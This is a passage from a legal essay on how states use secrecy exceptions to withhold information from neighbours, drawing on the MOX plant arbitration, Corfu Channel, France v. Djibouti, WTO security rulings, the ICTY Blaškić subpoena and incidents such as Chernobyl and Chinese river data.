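Griffith's central argument was that the government had weighed the economic data against the pollution. Euratom law allowed the discharges only if their benefits outweighed the detriments. In its 1998 draft decision, the Environment Agency found the balance "broadly neutral" on safety, waste, radioactive discharges and similar matters, then turned to the economic case, which it found compelling. The figures in the reports were therefore a large part of why the government permitted the discharges. Griffith thought it futile to give Ireland access to the environmental side of the balance without the economic data. The United Kingdom argued that the environmental questions had ended with the finding of neutrality and that everything afterwards was commercial.

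Griffith also accused the majority of misreading Article 9(2) by treating "on the state of the maritime area" as a condition for all the information the article covers, although the text lists activities likely to harm the sea separately. He seems right. The majority ended by asking whether the redacted items, such as sales forecasts, were themselves likely to harm the sea, which nobody had claimed. The question under the treaty is whether the information is about an activity that is likely to do so.

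Griffith thought the tribunal should have asked whether each report as a whole fell within Article 9(2), and then used the exceptions to remove particular passages. An English judge had taken this approach to an agreement for building a toll motorway. The judge held that a commercial document can contain environmental information, and that confidentiality rules then determine which parts the authorities may withhold.

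Griffith based his argument about the burden of proof on the precautionary principle in Article 2 of the OSPAR Convention, which requires preventive measures when there are reasonable grounds for concern, even without conclusive evidence of a causal link. He inferred that the United Kingdom had to prove that the discharges would do no harm. This goes further than the text, which sets out when states must take preventive measures but does not assign the burden of proof in a dispute over documents.

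His simpler objection, which does not depend on precaution, was that the majority found against Ireland on the likelihood of harm without discussing any evidence about it. The two governments had hardly argued about whether the discharges would be harmful, because they were arguing about the connection between the reports and the discharges. The tribunal could have asked for further submissions, as it had in January 2003 on another part of Article 9(2). The majority also did not cite the European Commission's 1997 opinion, which would have given the finding some support.

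Griffith had one more argument for disclosure, which did not require proof of harm. An annex to the Convention requires states to authorise or regulate discharges into the sea, so he considered the approval of the plant a measure "in accordance with the Convention", and the reports information about that measure. But the decision of October 2001 was arguably not the kind of authorisation the annex requires, because the plant could operate within Sellafield's existing discharge limits and ministers approved it under Euratom law. The majority gave the argument very little attention, saying that both governments considered the words about harmful activities decisive.

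The strongest argument for the majority is that Ireland already had the most important information. According to the United Kingdom, Ireland had known for years what the plant was likely to discharge and did not challenge the estimates of radiation doses. The United Kingdom also said that it had removed nothing about the reprocessing plant from the published reports, and that neither report contained the cost of meeting safety standards, which Ireland had hoped to find. If so, the full reports would have told Ireland little about the condition of the sea, even if they told it more about BNFL's profits.

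That defence works well for the price of fuel and the number of employees, but it is much weaker for maximum throughput, the plant's life span and the number of transports, which affect how much radioactive material could escape, for how long and where. The majority dismissed all 14 categories together, so it did not have to explain why the number of plutonium shipments through a sea is not information about an activity that might harm that sea.

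Griffith's own test has the opposite fault. He required only "any relationship" between the information and the plant's future harmful effects, which would cover almost every document in the approval file, including the staffing figures. He relied on the exceptions to narrow this. They would protect trade secrets, but the United Kingdom would still have to hand over material that was irrelevant and not secret. That seems acceptable, since disclosing such material does a state little harm, and an affected state may lose a lot if the state of origin can decide what is relevant.

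States have since dealt with part of the problem by broadening the definition of environmental information. The Aarhus Convention's definition includes "cost-benefit and other economic analyses and assumptions used in environmental decision-making". Both governments had signed the Convention but not ratified it, so the majority refused to apply it, though they conceded that Ireland's claim might arguably have succeeded under some of the newer texts. The European Union had adopted a similar definition in January 2003, after the hearing, and Griffith criticised the majority for ignoring it. Under these newer definitions, reports like PA's and ADL's would probably count as environmental information, and the outcome would then depend on whether they could be withheld as confidential.

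### A definition in place of an exception

Because the tribunal held that Article 9(2) did not cover the information, it did not have to decide whether the exception for commercial confidentiality justified the United Kingdom's redactions. If it had reached that question, the United Kingdom would have had to defend the redactions under national law and give reasons for them. Ireland argued that the MOX plant had no viable competitors who could benefit from the figures, that the British government had not explained how disclosure would harm BNFL, and that the public interest should prevail in any case. The government maintained that its letters had given adequate reasons.

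The ruling let the United Kingdom withhold more than the exception could have, because on Ireland's account the United Kingdom had not claimed confidentiality for ten of the 14 categories. A narrow definition of relevant information can therefore have the same effect as a secrecy exception, without the exception's conditions. The state does not have to identify a protected interest, show that disclosure would harm it or release the parts of a document that are not sensitive.

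The same is true of Article 14 of the ILC Articles, where the remaining duty applies only when a state withholds information that it would otherwise have to provide. If a state of origin persuades the affected state or a tribunal that Article 8 never covered a document, it does not have to provide a summary instead. A government that wants to disclose as little as possible would therefore argue that the information is irrelevant and claim secrecy only as a fallback, as the United Kingdom did. A government that hosts an AI developer could do the same.

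Ireland might have done somewhat better under the ILC Articles. Article 8 covers the information on which the assessment of harm is based, which need not include a business case. But Article 10 lists the activity's value to the state of origin among the factors the two states weigh in their consultations, and Ireland could have argued that it needed the figures to do so. The Espoo Convention lists what the assessment documentation must contain, which leaves less room for disputes about relevance, but the list does not include a project's profitability.

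The majority's approach is also circular, because Ireland had to show that harm was likely before it could obtain information that it wanted partly to assess the harm. Ireland could at least draw on BNFL's environmental statement, the European Commission's opinion and two partly published reports. An affected state whose neighbour has published nothing would find it much harder to meet this standard.

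### What Ireland obtained

The Irish government did not obtain any of the redacted text through the OSPAR case. The tribunal let Ireland's independent lawyers read both reports in full at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague after they had signed confidentiality undertakings, but they could not tell their client what they had read. They could take notes during the hearing but had to return them at the end for destruction. Ireland also asked for access for Gordon MacKerron, its expert witness on the economics of the plant. The tribunal declined "at this stage" and never changed its decision, so the person on Ireland's side who was best able to judge the figures did not see them.

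The Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page, *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, lists five procedural decisions and the final award, but no later ruling. Each government paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's. Ireland had got more information from the public consultations than from the arbitration, because in 1999 ministers restored some of the material missing from PA's report after Ireland and others objected.

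Ireland also brought a separate case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Before the arbitrators were appointed, it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from commissioning the plant. The tribunal refused on 3 December 2001, but it ordered the two states to cooperate. According to the order, as quoted in Griffith's dissent, they had to exchange further information about the possible consequences of commissioning for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks or effects of the plant's operation, and devise measures, as appropriate, to prevent pollution.

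The Hamburg tribunal made this order without deciding whether the plant would cause harm, so Ireland became entitled to information without first proving the point on which it later lost the OSPAR case. The order also required Ireland to share what it knew. But it covered only consequences for the Irish Sea, and the United Kingdom could still have argued that sales forecasts and fuel prices were irrelevant to these. In July 2003, a year and a half after BNFL commissioned the plant, Griffith wrote that the two governments were still exchanging evidence about possible harm. The main law of the sea case was also unresolved.

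## Who decides that information is secret

A state that invokes a secrecy exception makes the first decision itself, because only it has the documents. Whether anyone can review that decision depends first on whether a court or tribunal has jurisdiction, and then on its powers and the wording of the exception. The arbitrators in the MOX plant case found that the treaty did not cover Ireland's request, so they did not decide whether the British figures were confidential, or how much of that question was theirs to decide.

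The main rulings on who decides that information is secret come from disputes about mines in a strait, a judge's death, war crimes and trade. None of them concerns the ILC Articles or the Espoo Convention, so they apply to the duty to inform a neighbour only by analogy.

### Objective and self-judging clauses

An objective clause lets a state withhold information that is vital to its security, and a court can review whether the information really is vital. A self-judging clause lets the state withhold information that it considers vital, so a court can at most review whether the state honestly thought so.

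The ICJ relied on this distinction in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for armed rebels. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The Court held that it could decide for itself whether the American measures were necessary, partly because the treaty left out the words "it considers", which the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had used.

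| Clause | What the state may withhold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ILC Articles, Article 14 | Information "vital" to national security or to protecting industrial secrets | Objective |
| Law of the sea convention, Article 302 | Information whose disclosure is contrary to the essential interests of its security | Objective |
| Espoo Convention, Article 2(8) | Information that national law protects and whose supply would be prejudicial | Objective in form, but national law defines what is protected |
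| GATT, Article XXI(a) | Information whose disclosure it "considers" contrary to its essential security interests | Self-judging |

Article 14 is firmly at the objective end, probably deliberately, since the Commission could have followed the GATT wording. Seven years later it again used "vital" without "considers", in an exception for national defence or security in the United Nations' *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers* (2008). The intellectual property ground is objective too, but it leaves a reviewer little to test.

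Article 302 of the law of the sea convention is also objective, and it expressly preserves each party's right to use the convention's procedures for settling disputes. A state therefore cannot argue that a claim of secrecy removes the case from the court. It may still be able to avoid the court under Article 298, which lets states exclude disputes about military activities from the compulsory procedures.

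Under the Espoo Convention, a reviewer could test a state's claim that disclosure would cause harm, but a state with a broad secrecy law has already decided most of the question in its own favour.

GATT Article XXI(a) gives the state the most freedom, because its only condition is the state's own opinion. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in 1949, the United States declined to name the goods it thought most strategic, telling the other members that it considered doing so contrary to its security interest. The members voted to reject the complaint.

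### Review under a self-judging clause

The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008) shows how much a court can check when a state has the right to judge for itself. Djibouti was investigating the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died there in 1995, and in November 2004 it asked France for the 35-volume file of the French investigation. A 1986 convention required the two states to help each other in criminal cases, but Article 2(c) let a state refuse if it considered that helping would be likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

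In January 2005 a senior official at the French justice ministry wrote that he had asked for all steps to be taken to send a copy of the file by the end of February. On 8 February the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused to release it. The file contained declassified intelligence documents, and she thought that handing them to a foreign political authority would endanger France's fundamental interests and the security of its agents. In June the French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was not in a position to comply.

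Djibouti accepted that the clause gave France wide discretion, but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith. The Court agreed that France had to act in good faith. It checked whether the reasons for refusing were among those the convention allowed, and whether the person who refused had the authority to do so under French law. It found that France met both conditions. The Court did not ask whether sending the file would have harmed France.

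Djibouti had also suggested that France send the file with some documents removed or blacked out. The Court remarked that Clément's decision did not make clear why this was impossible. France explained only in its pleadings that information from some 25 intelligence notes ran through the whole file. The Court still accepted the refusal and, according to a case summary by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, declined to order France to send the file with pages removed. The Court missed an opportunity here, because someone could have tested the French explanation by comparing the notes with the file, without forming any opinion about French security.

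France did lose on the duty to give reasons, which was in a separate article of the convention. It said it had sent Djibouti's ambassador a letter citing Article 2(c), but could not prove it. The Court held that a bare reference to the clause would not have been enough anyway, and that France owed "some brief further explanation". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state change its request to avoid the obstacle. France could not make up for its silence by giving its reasons years later in court.

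Djibouti gained little from its victory. The Court held that France could rely on the exception even though it had not given its reasons, because the convention did not make the exception conditional on giving them. The International Court of Justice's press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), records that the remedy was the finding of a breach. Djibouti had also never replied to the ambassador's letter to ask for the grounds. A state that receives a refusal should ask for them at once, in writing.

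Panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the GATT, have gone further. In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia relied on Article XXI(b), which lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain listed situations, including a "war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its use of this exception, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed that members decide such matters for themselves.

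The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* rejected that argument in April 2019. It held that the words "it considers" leave the member to judge whether its measure is necessary, but that a panel can decide from the facts whether one of the listed situations exists. The member defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests.

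Russia then won the case. The panel relied on public evidence to find that there was an emergency, such as a General Assembly resolution that treated the situation in Ukraine as an armed conflict and other states' sanctions. Russia had described its security interests mostly by allusion, and the panel accepted this because the conflict was so serious. It added that a member whose emergency was further from war would have to be more specific.

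Later panels took much the same approach but ruled at least partly against the states invoking security. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that could justify keeping a Qatari broadcaster from obtaining Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute commercial pirates who copied the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 several panels ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". They found that the situations the United States cited were not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

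The United States responded that panels have no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions and that it would not change its measures. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The appeals therefore kept the rulings from taking effect. The panels' interpretation may be correct, but they have not been able to impose it on the United States, the member that objects to it most strongly.

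These cases all concern trade measures under paragraph (b), and their reasoning is hard to transfer to paragraph (a), on information. The panels could review the claims because paragraph (b) lists situations whose existence is a question of fact. Paragraph (a) has no such list, so a panel could review only whether the member acted in good faith and perhaps whether it met a duty to name the interest at stake. A member could also use paragraph (a) to withhold the evidence that a panel needs to assess its claim under paragraph (b).

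### A judge who reads the secret documents

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council created in 1993, found a way to examine secret documents without publishing them. Its prosecutor wanted military records from Croatia for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. According to *Subpoena Appeal Hearing* (1997), by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, the prosecution believed the records would prove Croatia's part in Bosnian Croat operations in central Bosnia in 1992 and 1993. Croatia refused, citing its sovereignty and national security.

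The ICTY appeals chamber held in October 1997 that Croatia could not withhold the documents on security grounds. The tribunal's statute required states to comply with its orders and made no exception for secrets. The judges added that a blanket right to withhold could defeat the purpose of a war crimes court, since a commander's guilt may depend on military records. They also doubted whether Australian and New Zealand laws letting the authorities refuse requests that would prejudice national security were compatible with the statute.

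The tribunal got this power from the Security Council, which can override states' domestic jurisdiction when it acts to enforce peace. The judges accepted that customary law otherwise protects a state's national security from outside interference. The holding therefore doesn't automatically apply to the ILC Articles, which contain an express exception and don't rest on the Security Council's authority.

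The procedure the judges suggested is easier to borrow. A single judge reads the documents in a closed hearing with only the state present, and nobody makes a transcript. The state supplies certified translations so the tribunal's translators need not see the papers. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant or whose relevance is outweighed by a legitimate security concern. The state may black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official signs a short statement of the reasons.

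A state acting in good faith may withhold one or two exceptionally sensitive documents even from that judge if they have little relevance. The responsible minister must then sign a statement that confirms he has personally examined the document, summarises it, and explains why it matters little to the trial and why the state wants to withhold it. If the judge is still not satisfied, the trial chamber can find that the state has failed to comply and have the finding sent to the Security Council.

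The appeals chamber cited earlier bodies that had obtained sensitive documents from states and examined them in private: a German-American claims commission in the 1930s, the International Labour Organisation's administrative tribunal and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The judges did not all agree on the method, though. Karibi-Whyte (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Adolphus G. Karibi-Whyte*, joined the judgment on every issue except the procedure for testing a security claim.

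The ruling did not produce the documents. The chamber cancelled the original subpoena because the tribunal may address binding orders to states but not to their officials, so the prosecutor had to ask for a new order against Croatia alone. IWPR pointed out that only the Security Council, states and intergovernmental organisations could impose sanctions. Croatia opened its archives only after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999. The tribunal sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in March 2000, and in 2004 the appeals chamber, which had much more evidence, reduced this to nine. His lawyers blamed the delay partly on Croatia's failure to cooperate. The prosecutor had wanted the records to prove guilt, so neither side could have known beforehand which of them the secrecy would harm.

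### What courts infer from silence

When a state withholds a document, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means it assumes the document would have harmed that state's case. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) is the usual authority, although the Court inferred a great deal against Albania and nothing against the United Kingdom.

The United Kingdom had to prove that Albania knew about the minefield that damaged British warships. The Court held that when a state has exclusive control of the place where the harm arose, the victim often can't obtain direct proof, so it may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. That control does not by itself shift the burden of proof, and the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

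The evidence met this standard, and the Court concluded that Albania had known of the mines. Albania had watched the strait closely and had even fired at passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the field would have taken more than two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small, blacked-out ship sail past an Albanian lookout post, and observers there saw it clearly. Albania also did not investigate the explosions or warn shipping about the mines once it must have known of them.

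Albania argued in turn that the British passage had violated its sovereignty, because the warships had orders to spy on its coastal defences. A British commander's report mentioned studying the defences "with reference to XCU", a set of naval orders. The Court asked for these orders, but the British government refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

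The Court drew no adverse conclusion. It accepted the British representative's statement that the orders covered only what to do if the coast opened fire, and it found that the actual events were consistent with innocent passage. The ships did not fire, even after hitting mines. The United Kingdom won on this point, but the Court found that it had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines three weeks later.

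Most of the difference is due to there being much more independent evidence against Albania. Still, the Court relied on the withholding state's own description of the documents, which it could not check. The secrecy also lasted long after any need to protect the fleet of 1946. Hansard (1981), the official report of debates, shows that a member of Parliament asked in 1981 about 113 records of the case that the government still withheld. A minister replied that officials were re-examining the unreleased Foreign Office papers.

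In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ again avoided drawing an inference from a state's refusal to disclose documents. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which commanded the Yugoslav army during the war. The minutes might have shown how far Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had given them to the Yugoslavia tribunal for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, and the tribunal had agreed to keep parts of them from the public to protect Serbia's national security. Serbia gave Bosnia only the redacted version, arguing that the missing passages were military secrets. The protection that had helped the tribunal obtain the full minutes therefore also helped keep them from the ICJ.

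Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce the full text. The Court declined, saying that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, above all from the records of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Bosnia then argued, citing Corfu Channel, that the Court should draw inferences from the redactions. The Court replied that it had "not failed to note" the suggestion, but the judgment does not show that the Court acted on it. The Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible.

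The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought that the minutes would probably have helped answer the central questions in the case, and that the Court should have demanded them or made Serbia bear the consequences of withholding them. His criticism is hard to answer because Bosnia's other evidence, however plentiful, came from outside the council, and the dispute was about what the council had decided.

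### Reviewing a refusal under Article 14

Suppose that the government hosting the pesticide plant has sent its neighbour a single page and withheld the rest, and that the neighbour takes the matter to an arbitral tribunal. The tribunal could begin by asking whether the state of origin has invoked Article 14. If the state sent only that page without claiming an exception, it is in breach of its duty to notify, and the tribunal need not consider secrecy. The state could not excuse itself by claiming ignorance either. In Corfu Channel the Court held that a state asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot just reply that it knows nothing, and may have to show what it did to find out.

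The tribunal could then ask for reasons. The state of origin could object, because Article 14, unlike the convention between France and Djibouti, does not separately require them. But Article 14 requires cooperation in good faith, and the purposes of giving reasons that the Court identified in 2008 also apply here. For example, a neighbour told that the reaction temperatures are secret can ask for the quantity of gas instead.

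A court reviewing a self-judging clause checks only that the state was sincere and relied on a permitted reason. But because "vital" is objective, the tribunal could also examine whether disclosure would damage a vital interest. It could sometimes do this without the document, by checking whether the government had published the same figures elsewhere or given them to an insurer or a foreign customer, and whether it claimed secrecy only after the neighbour objected to the plant. If this evidence were inconclusive, one arbitrator could read the papers in private, as in the Blaškić procedure.

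The tribunal would also have to look at what the state of origin provided in place of the secret information. Article 14 is stronger on this point than any of the clauses in the cases above, because it separately requires a partial answer. In 2008 the ICJ could uphold France's refusal without finding out whether France could have sent part of the file. Under Article 14, a state with a valid secret can still be in breach because it gave no estimate of how likely a leak was. A tribunal could find this breach by reading only what the neighbour received.

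A tribunal would draw inferences only as a last resort. In Corfu Channel the Court required near certainty because it was holding Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors. The parties to a dispute under Article 14 are trying to agree on precautions, so a lower standard of proof seems reasonable. If the state of origin will not disclose how much gas the plant stores, the tribunal could assume the largest amount that the visible tanks can hold and ask what safeguards that would require. This would give the state of origin a reason to release the real figure if it was lower. No court has yet done this, and the 2007 judgment suggests that the ICJ would hesitate.

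### The fact-finding commission

If the two states don't agree on another procedure, Article 19 of the ILC Articles lets the neighbour demand only a fact-finding commission, not a court hearing. Each state nominates one member, and the two members choose a chair who is a national of neither state. If they can't agree on a chair within three months, the UN Secretary-General can appoint one. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to nominate anyone, because the Secretary-General may then appoint a single person to act as the whole commission.

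The International Law Commission expected fact-finding commissions to hold hearings, question witnesses and visit sites, and it observed that states often end up in disputes because they misunderstand the facts. A commission seems well suited to disputes about secrecy, since it could let the neutral chair alone read the sensitive documents and report only what the neighbour needs to know. But Article 19 does not oblige a state to open its files or let the commission in. If the state of origin refused to cooperate, the chair and the neighbour's nominee could report the refusal, because the members decide by majority.

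The timetable is a more serious weakness. The two states first have six months to agree on another procedure, and finding a chair may take three more. That is longer than Article 8 requires the state of origin to wait before it authorises the plant, so unless that state agrees to wait longer, construction may begin before the commission reports on the risks.

### Can outsiders judge a state's security?

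Governments that oppose review argue that judges lack the knowledge to assess a threat. An intelligence service may know that an enemy is looking for one detail that seems harmless to anyone else. Explaining the danger to a tribunal may reveal more than the document itself, and a tribunal that makes a mistake does not have to defend the country afterwards. States may also refuse to join treaties that expose their secrets to review, or ignore the rulings, as the United States did at the WTO.

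The argument for review is that without it there is no real duty to inform. A state that can refuse any request by citing security is as free to withhold information as it would be without the treaty. The ICTY judges made a similar point about their own trials.

The case against review is strongest when the question is whether a particular document would help an enemy, and courts have mostly avoided this question. They have instead asked whether an emergency existed, whether the proper authority made the refusal, or whether the state explained itself. Judges can answer these questions without an intelligence briefing. The WTO panel that rejected Russia's claim of unlimited discretion still ruled in Russia's favour, which suggests that a state with a plausible security concern is unlikely to lose under this kind of review.

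The arguments for review are also better under Article 14 than under most clauses, because its drafters wrote "vital" rather than "considers" and added a duty to give as much information as possible. Both choices would be pointless if the right to withhold were unreviewable. The objection that states will not comply remains, and neither objective wording nor careful procedure can overcome it, but it applies to most of international law.

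### Disputes that never reach a court

This assumes that someone will review the refusal, which is unusual. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. Albania and the United Kingdom signed a special agreement after the Security Council recommended that they go to the Court. France accepted jurisdiction only after Djibouti filed its application, and the Court declined to consider the French arrest warrants against two Djiboutian officials because France's consent did not cover them. Few governments would volunteer to defend a claim of secrecy before the Court.

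There is no count of requests that states have refused without further proceedings, but the incentives are against litigation. It is slow and harms relations with a neighbour whose cooperation the affected state needs on other matters. It may also yield nothing, as it did for Ireland and Djibouti. An affected state may not even know that the state of origin has left something out. In most cases the ministry or company that holds the file therefore decides whether it is secret, and the affected state has to bargain for more information or get it by other means.

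## How states have used secrecy against their neighbours

Because so few refusals reach a court, most of what outsiders know about secrecy between neighbours comes from cases exposed when radiation crossed a border, expected data did not arrive, or a campaign group kept asking for a document. Cases in which a neighbour never learns that a file exists, or quietly accepts a refusal, go unreported. The public record therefore can't show how often states keep such secrets, and it overstates how often secrecy fails. It may also make secrecy look worse than it is, since two governments that settle a reasonable claim in private have no reason to publicise it. The record is better evidence of the methods states use and of what their neighbours can get in response.

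A formal claim under a secrecy exception is only one of those methods. A state can also stay silent, deny that anything happened or offer a technical excuse, and thereby avoid the conditions attached to the exception. Domestic classification is separate, because a law that makes data secret at home does not stop a government from giving the data to a neighbour. Slovakia's is the only case in the table that involved a formal claim over particular documents, and Slovakia made it against an Austrian campaign group, not Austria.

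| Case | Method and ground | What the state withheld | What it gave instead | Review and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Indian flood data, 2017 | Technical excuse: work on measuring stations | Water levels, flow and rainfall | Nothing that season | No review; China resumed sending data in 2018 |
| Soviet Union and Chernobyl, 1986 | Silence; no ground | The accident itself, for nearly three days | A brief statement, then a long report four months later | No court; states concluded a notification treaty |
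| Belarus and the Astravyets reactors, from 2008 | Silence, by Lithuania's account | Answers to questions about safety and the environment | Assessment documents | Espoo bodies found breaches; the plant opened |
| Colombia and its herbicide, to 2013 | Non-disclosure, by Ecuador's account; no court tested the ground | The exact composition of the spray | The main ingredient and safety studies | Settlement before the ICJ could rule |
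| United States and the health regulations, 2006 | Advance claim: military effectiveness | Some reports of health risks abroad | The duty to report emergencies at home remained | No review; Iran objected |
| Slovakia and the Mochovce reactors, from 2013 | Formal claim: sabotage | Details of equipment and radioactive contents | Redacted documents and data on waste | The Aarhus committee found a breach; a Slovak court upheld later redactions |

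### River data: secret at home, shared by agreement

India and China both restrict data on rivers that cross their borders. India classifies flow records for the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra basins, and Indian researchers who want them generally have to apply and promise to keep them secret. Chinese secrecy rules cover data on international rivers. Neither country has joined the UN Watercourses Convention, which China voted against in 1997, so neither has to invoke the convention's secrecy exception to withhold this data.

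Both countries still share some of these figures under separate agreements. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 requires India and Pakistan to exchange daily flow records every month, and it contains no secrecy exception. India also sends Bangladesh flood data during the monsoon. A foreign government can therefore receive figures that an Indian citizen can't freely obtain, and for an affected state, having an agreement matters much more than how the data is classified domestically.

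India lies downstream of China on the Brahmaputra and the Sutlej. Under a 2002 agreement, China sent India readings from three stations on the upper Brahmaputra from June to mid-October. The two countries made a similar agreement for the Sutlej in 2005, after a landslide lake in Tibet had threatened areas downstream. Flood-season readings help India warn its population, but they show little about how much water Chinese dams hold back in the dry months, and India would need that information in a dispute over supply. Limiting the readings to the flood season has much the same effect as a secrecy exception, without requiring China to justify withholding the rest.

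In the summer of 2017, while Indian and Chinese troops faced each other on the Doklam plateau, India's foreign ministry said that it had received no river data from China that season. China replied in September that it could not collect the readings because it was upgrading its monitoring stations after flood damage. The BBC reported that Bangladesh, further downstream on the Brahmaputra, was still receiving data from China. If that was right, China's explanation is hard to believe, unless Bangladesh's data came from other stations. India had no forum in which to test the explanation. China resumed sending data in 2018.

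China's agreements to share river data with India expired in 2020 for the Sutlej and in 2023 for the Brahmaputra. In August 2025 China agreed to share data in emergencies, on humanitarian grounds. In April that year India suspended its Indus treaty with Pakistan after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. This stopped the routine exchange of data, but in August India still passed on flood warnings through its diplomats. Both governments were willing to warn of immediate danger but withheld the regular data that would let a neighbour judge the danger for itself. They also presented the warnings as a humanitarian gesture, which they could withdraw.

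Satellites have weakened this kind of secrecy. In April 2020 Alan Basist and Claude Williams, two American researchers, used satellite measurements of surface wetness to estimate the natural flow of the upper Mekong. They concluded that Chinese dams had held back unusual amounts of water in 2019 while countries downstream suffered a drought. China disputed the finding, and the Mekong River Commission, which represents four downstream states, questioned parts of the method. Later that year China agreed to give the commission data year-round instead of only in the flood season. The study may not have caused the change, but China had less to gain from withholding figures that outsiders could estimate and publish.

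### Chernobyl and the exclusion of weapons

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing, though it did not claim any right to secrecy. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination from outside the plant. Swedish diplomats made inquiries in Moscow without success, and the Soviet news agency did not report the accident until that evening, in a few sentences. By then, countries downwind had lost nearly three days in which they could have advised people about contaminated food and milk.

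In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave a long and unexpectedly open account of the Chernobyl accident to a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, putting most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992 the agency's nuclear safety advisers revised their assessment after receiving new information and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design. The foreign experts in Vienna had seen plenty of technical detail, but they couldn't tell that an important part was missing.

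No state took the Soviet Union to court over the Chernobyl accident. The 1986 convention that followed requires states to report accidents involving reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material, but not accidents with nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, a state "may" notify others of accidents outside the list. The five recognised nuclear powers said they intended to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

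The convention's drafters protected military secrets by limiting the scope of the duty to inform, much as the tribunal in the MOX plant case did by interpretation. A state that keeps quiet about a damaged warhead therefore does not have to invoke an exception. This limit was probably needed to get the nuclear powers to join. The rest of the convention is valuable, but it leaves out accidents that a military government would be most tempted to hide.

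In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. The defence ministry first described an accident with a liquid-fuel rocket engine, and two days later the company mentioned a radioactive power source. Several Russian monitoring stations that contribute data to the nuclear test ban treaty organisation stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident did not concern the organisation. Neighbouring countries measured no dangerous release, so the 1986 convention probably did not require notification.

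A state can evade even the duties the convention does contain by denying responsibility. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. A large group of European scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at the Mayak plant. Russia's nuclear company denied that any of its facilities was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, which made it easier for governments not to pursue the matter.

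### Silence under the Espoo Convention

Lithuania's dispute with Belarus over the Astravyets nuclear plant, close to their border, shows why a state might never need the secrecy clause in Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention. Lithuania had taken part in the cross-border assessment since 2008. According to 15min's *Espoo committee*, a Lithuanian news report, the minister Valentinas Mazuronis said that Belarus had not answered questions about nuclear safety and environmental requirements despite many official requests. In June 2011, Lithuania complained to the convention's Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance. The committee drafted its final conclusions in March 2013.

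The parties to the convention considered the case in 2014 and again in February 2019, when they found that Belarus had broken the convention, partly because its documents did not properly explain why it had chosen that site over the alternatives. The first reactor began producing electricity in November 2020, more than nine years after Lithuania's complaint.

A state that doesn't answer never has to meet the conditions of Article 2(8), so Astravyets doesn't show how the committee would treat a genuine claim of secrecy. The case does suggest that the committee can criticise inadequate answers without seeing secret documents, by comparing the questions with the replies. That approach would also be useful for secrecy claims, but at Astravyets it took far too long to affect the decision to build.

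Belarus also restricted access by practical means. Belarusians could read the documents on the same project only at the plant directorate's offices in Minsk, and they could not make copies. Another committee, under the Aarhus Convention, held that this was not enough. Nobody had formally classified the documents, but a resident of another town would have had trouble using them.

### Colombia's herbicide

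From 2000, Colombia sprayed coca crops near its southern border from the air, with American support. Ecuador said that the spray drifted across the border and harmed people, crops and animals, and in March 2008 it took Colombia to the ICJ. It complained, among other things, that Colombia had not disclosed the spray's exact composition. The main ingredient was publicly known to be the weedkiller glyphosate, but additives also affect how toxic a spray is and how it behaves in the air.

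Herbicide manufacturers commonly treat their additives as trade secrets. A neighbour needs to know only the mixture's toxic properties and perhaps the identity of a few substances, not a recipe that a competitor could copy. Colombia relied on scientific studies which found that its herbicide spraying posed little risk to people. Ecuador could examine these studies, but it is hard to check or repeat a study of a mixture without knowing what the mixture contains.

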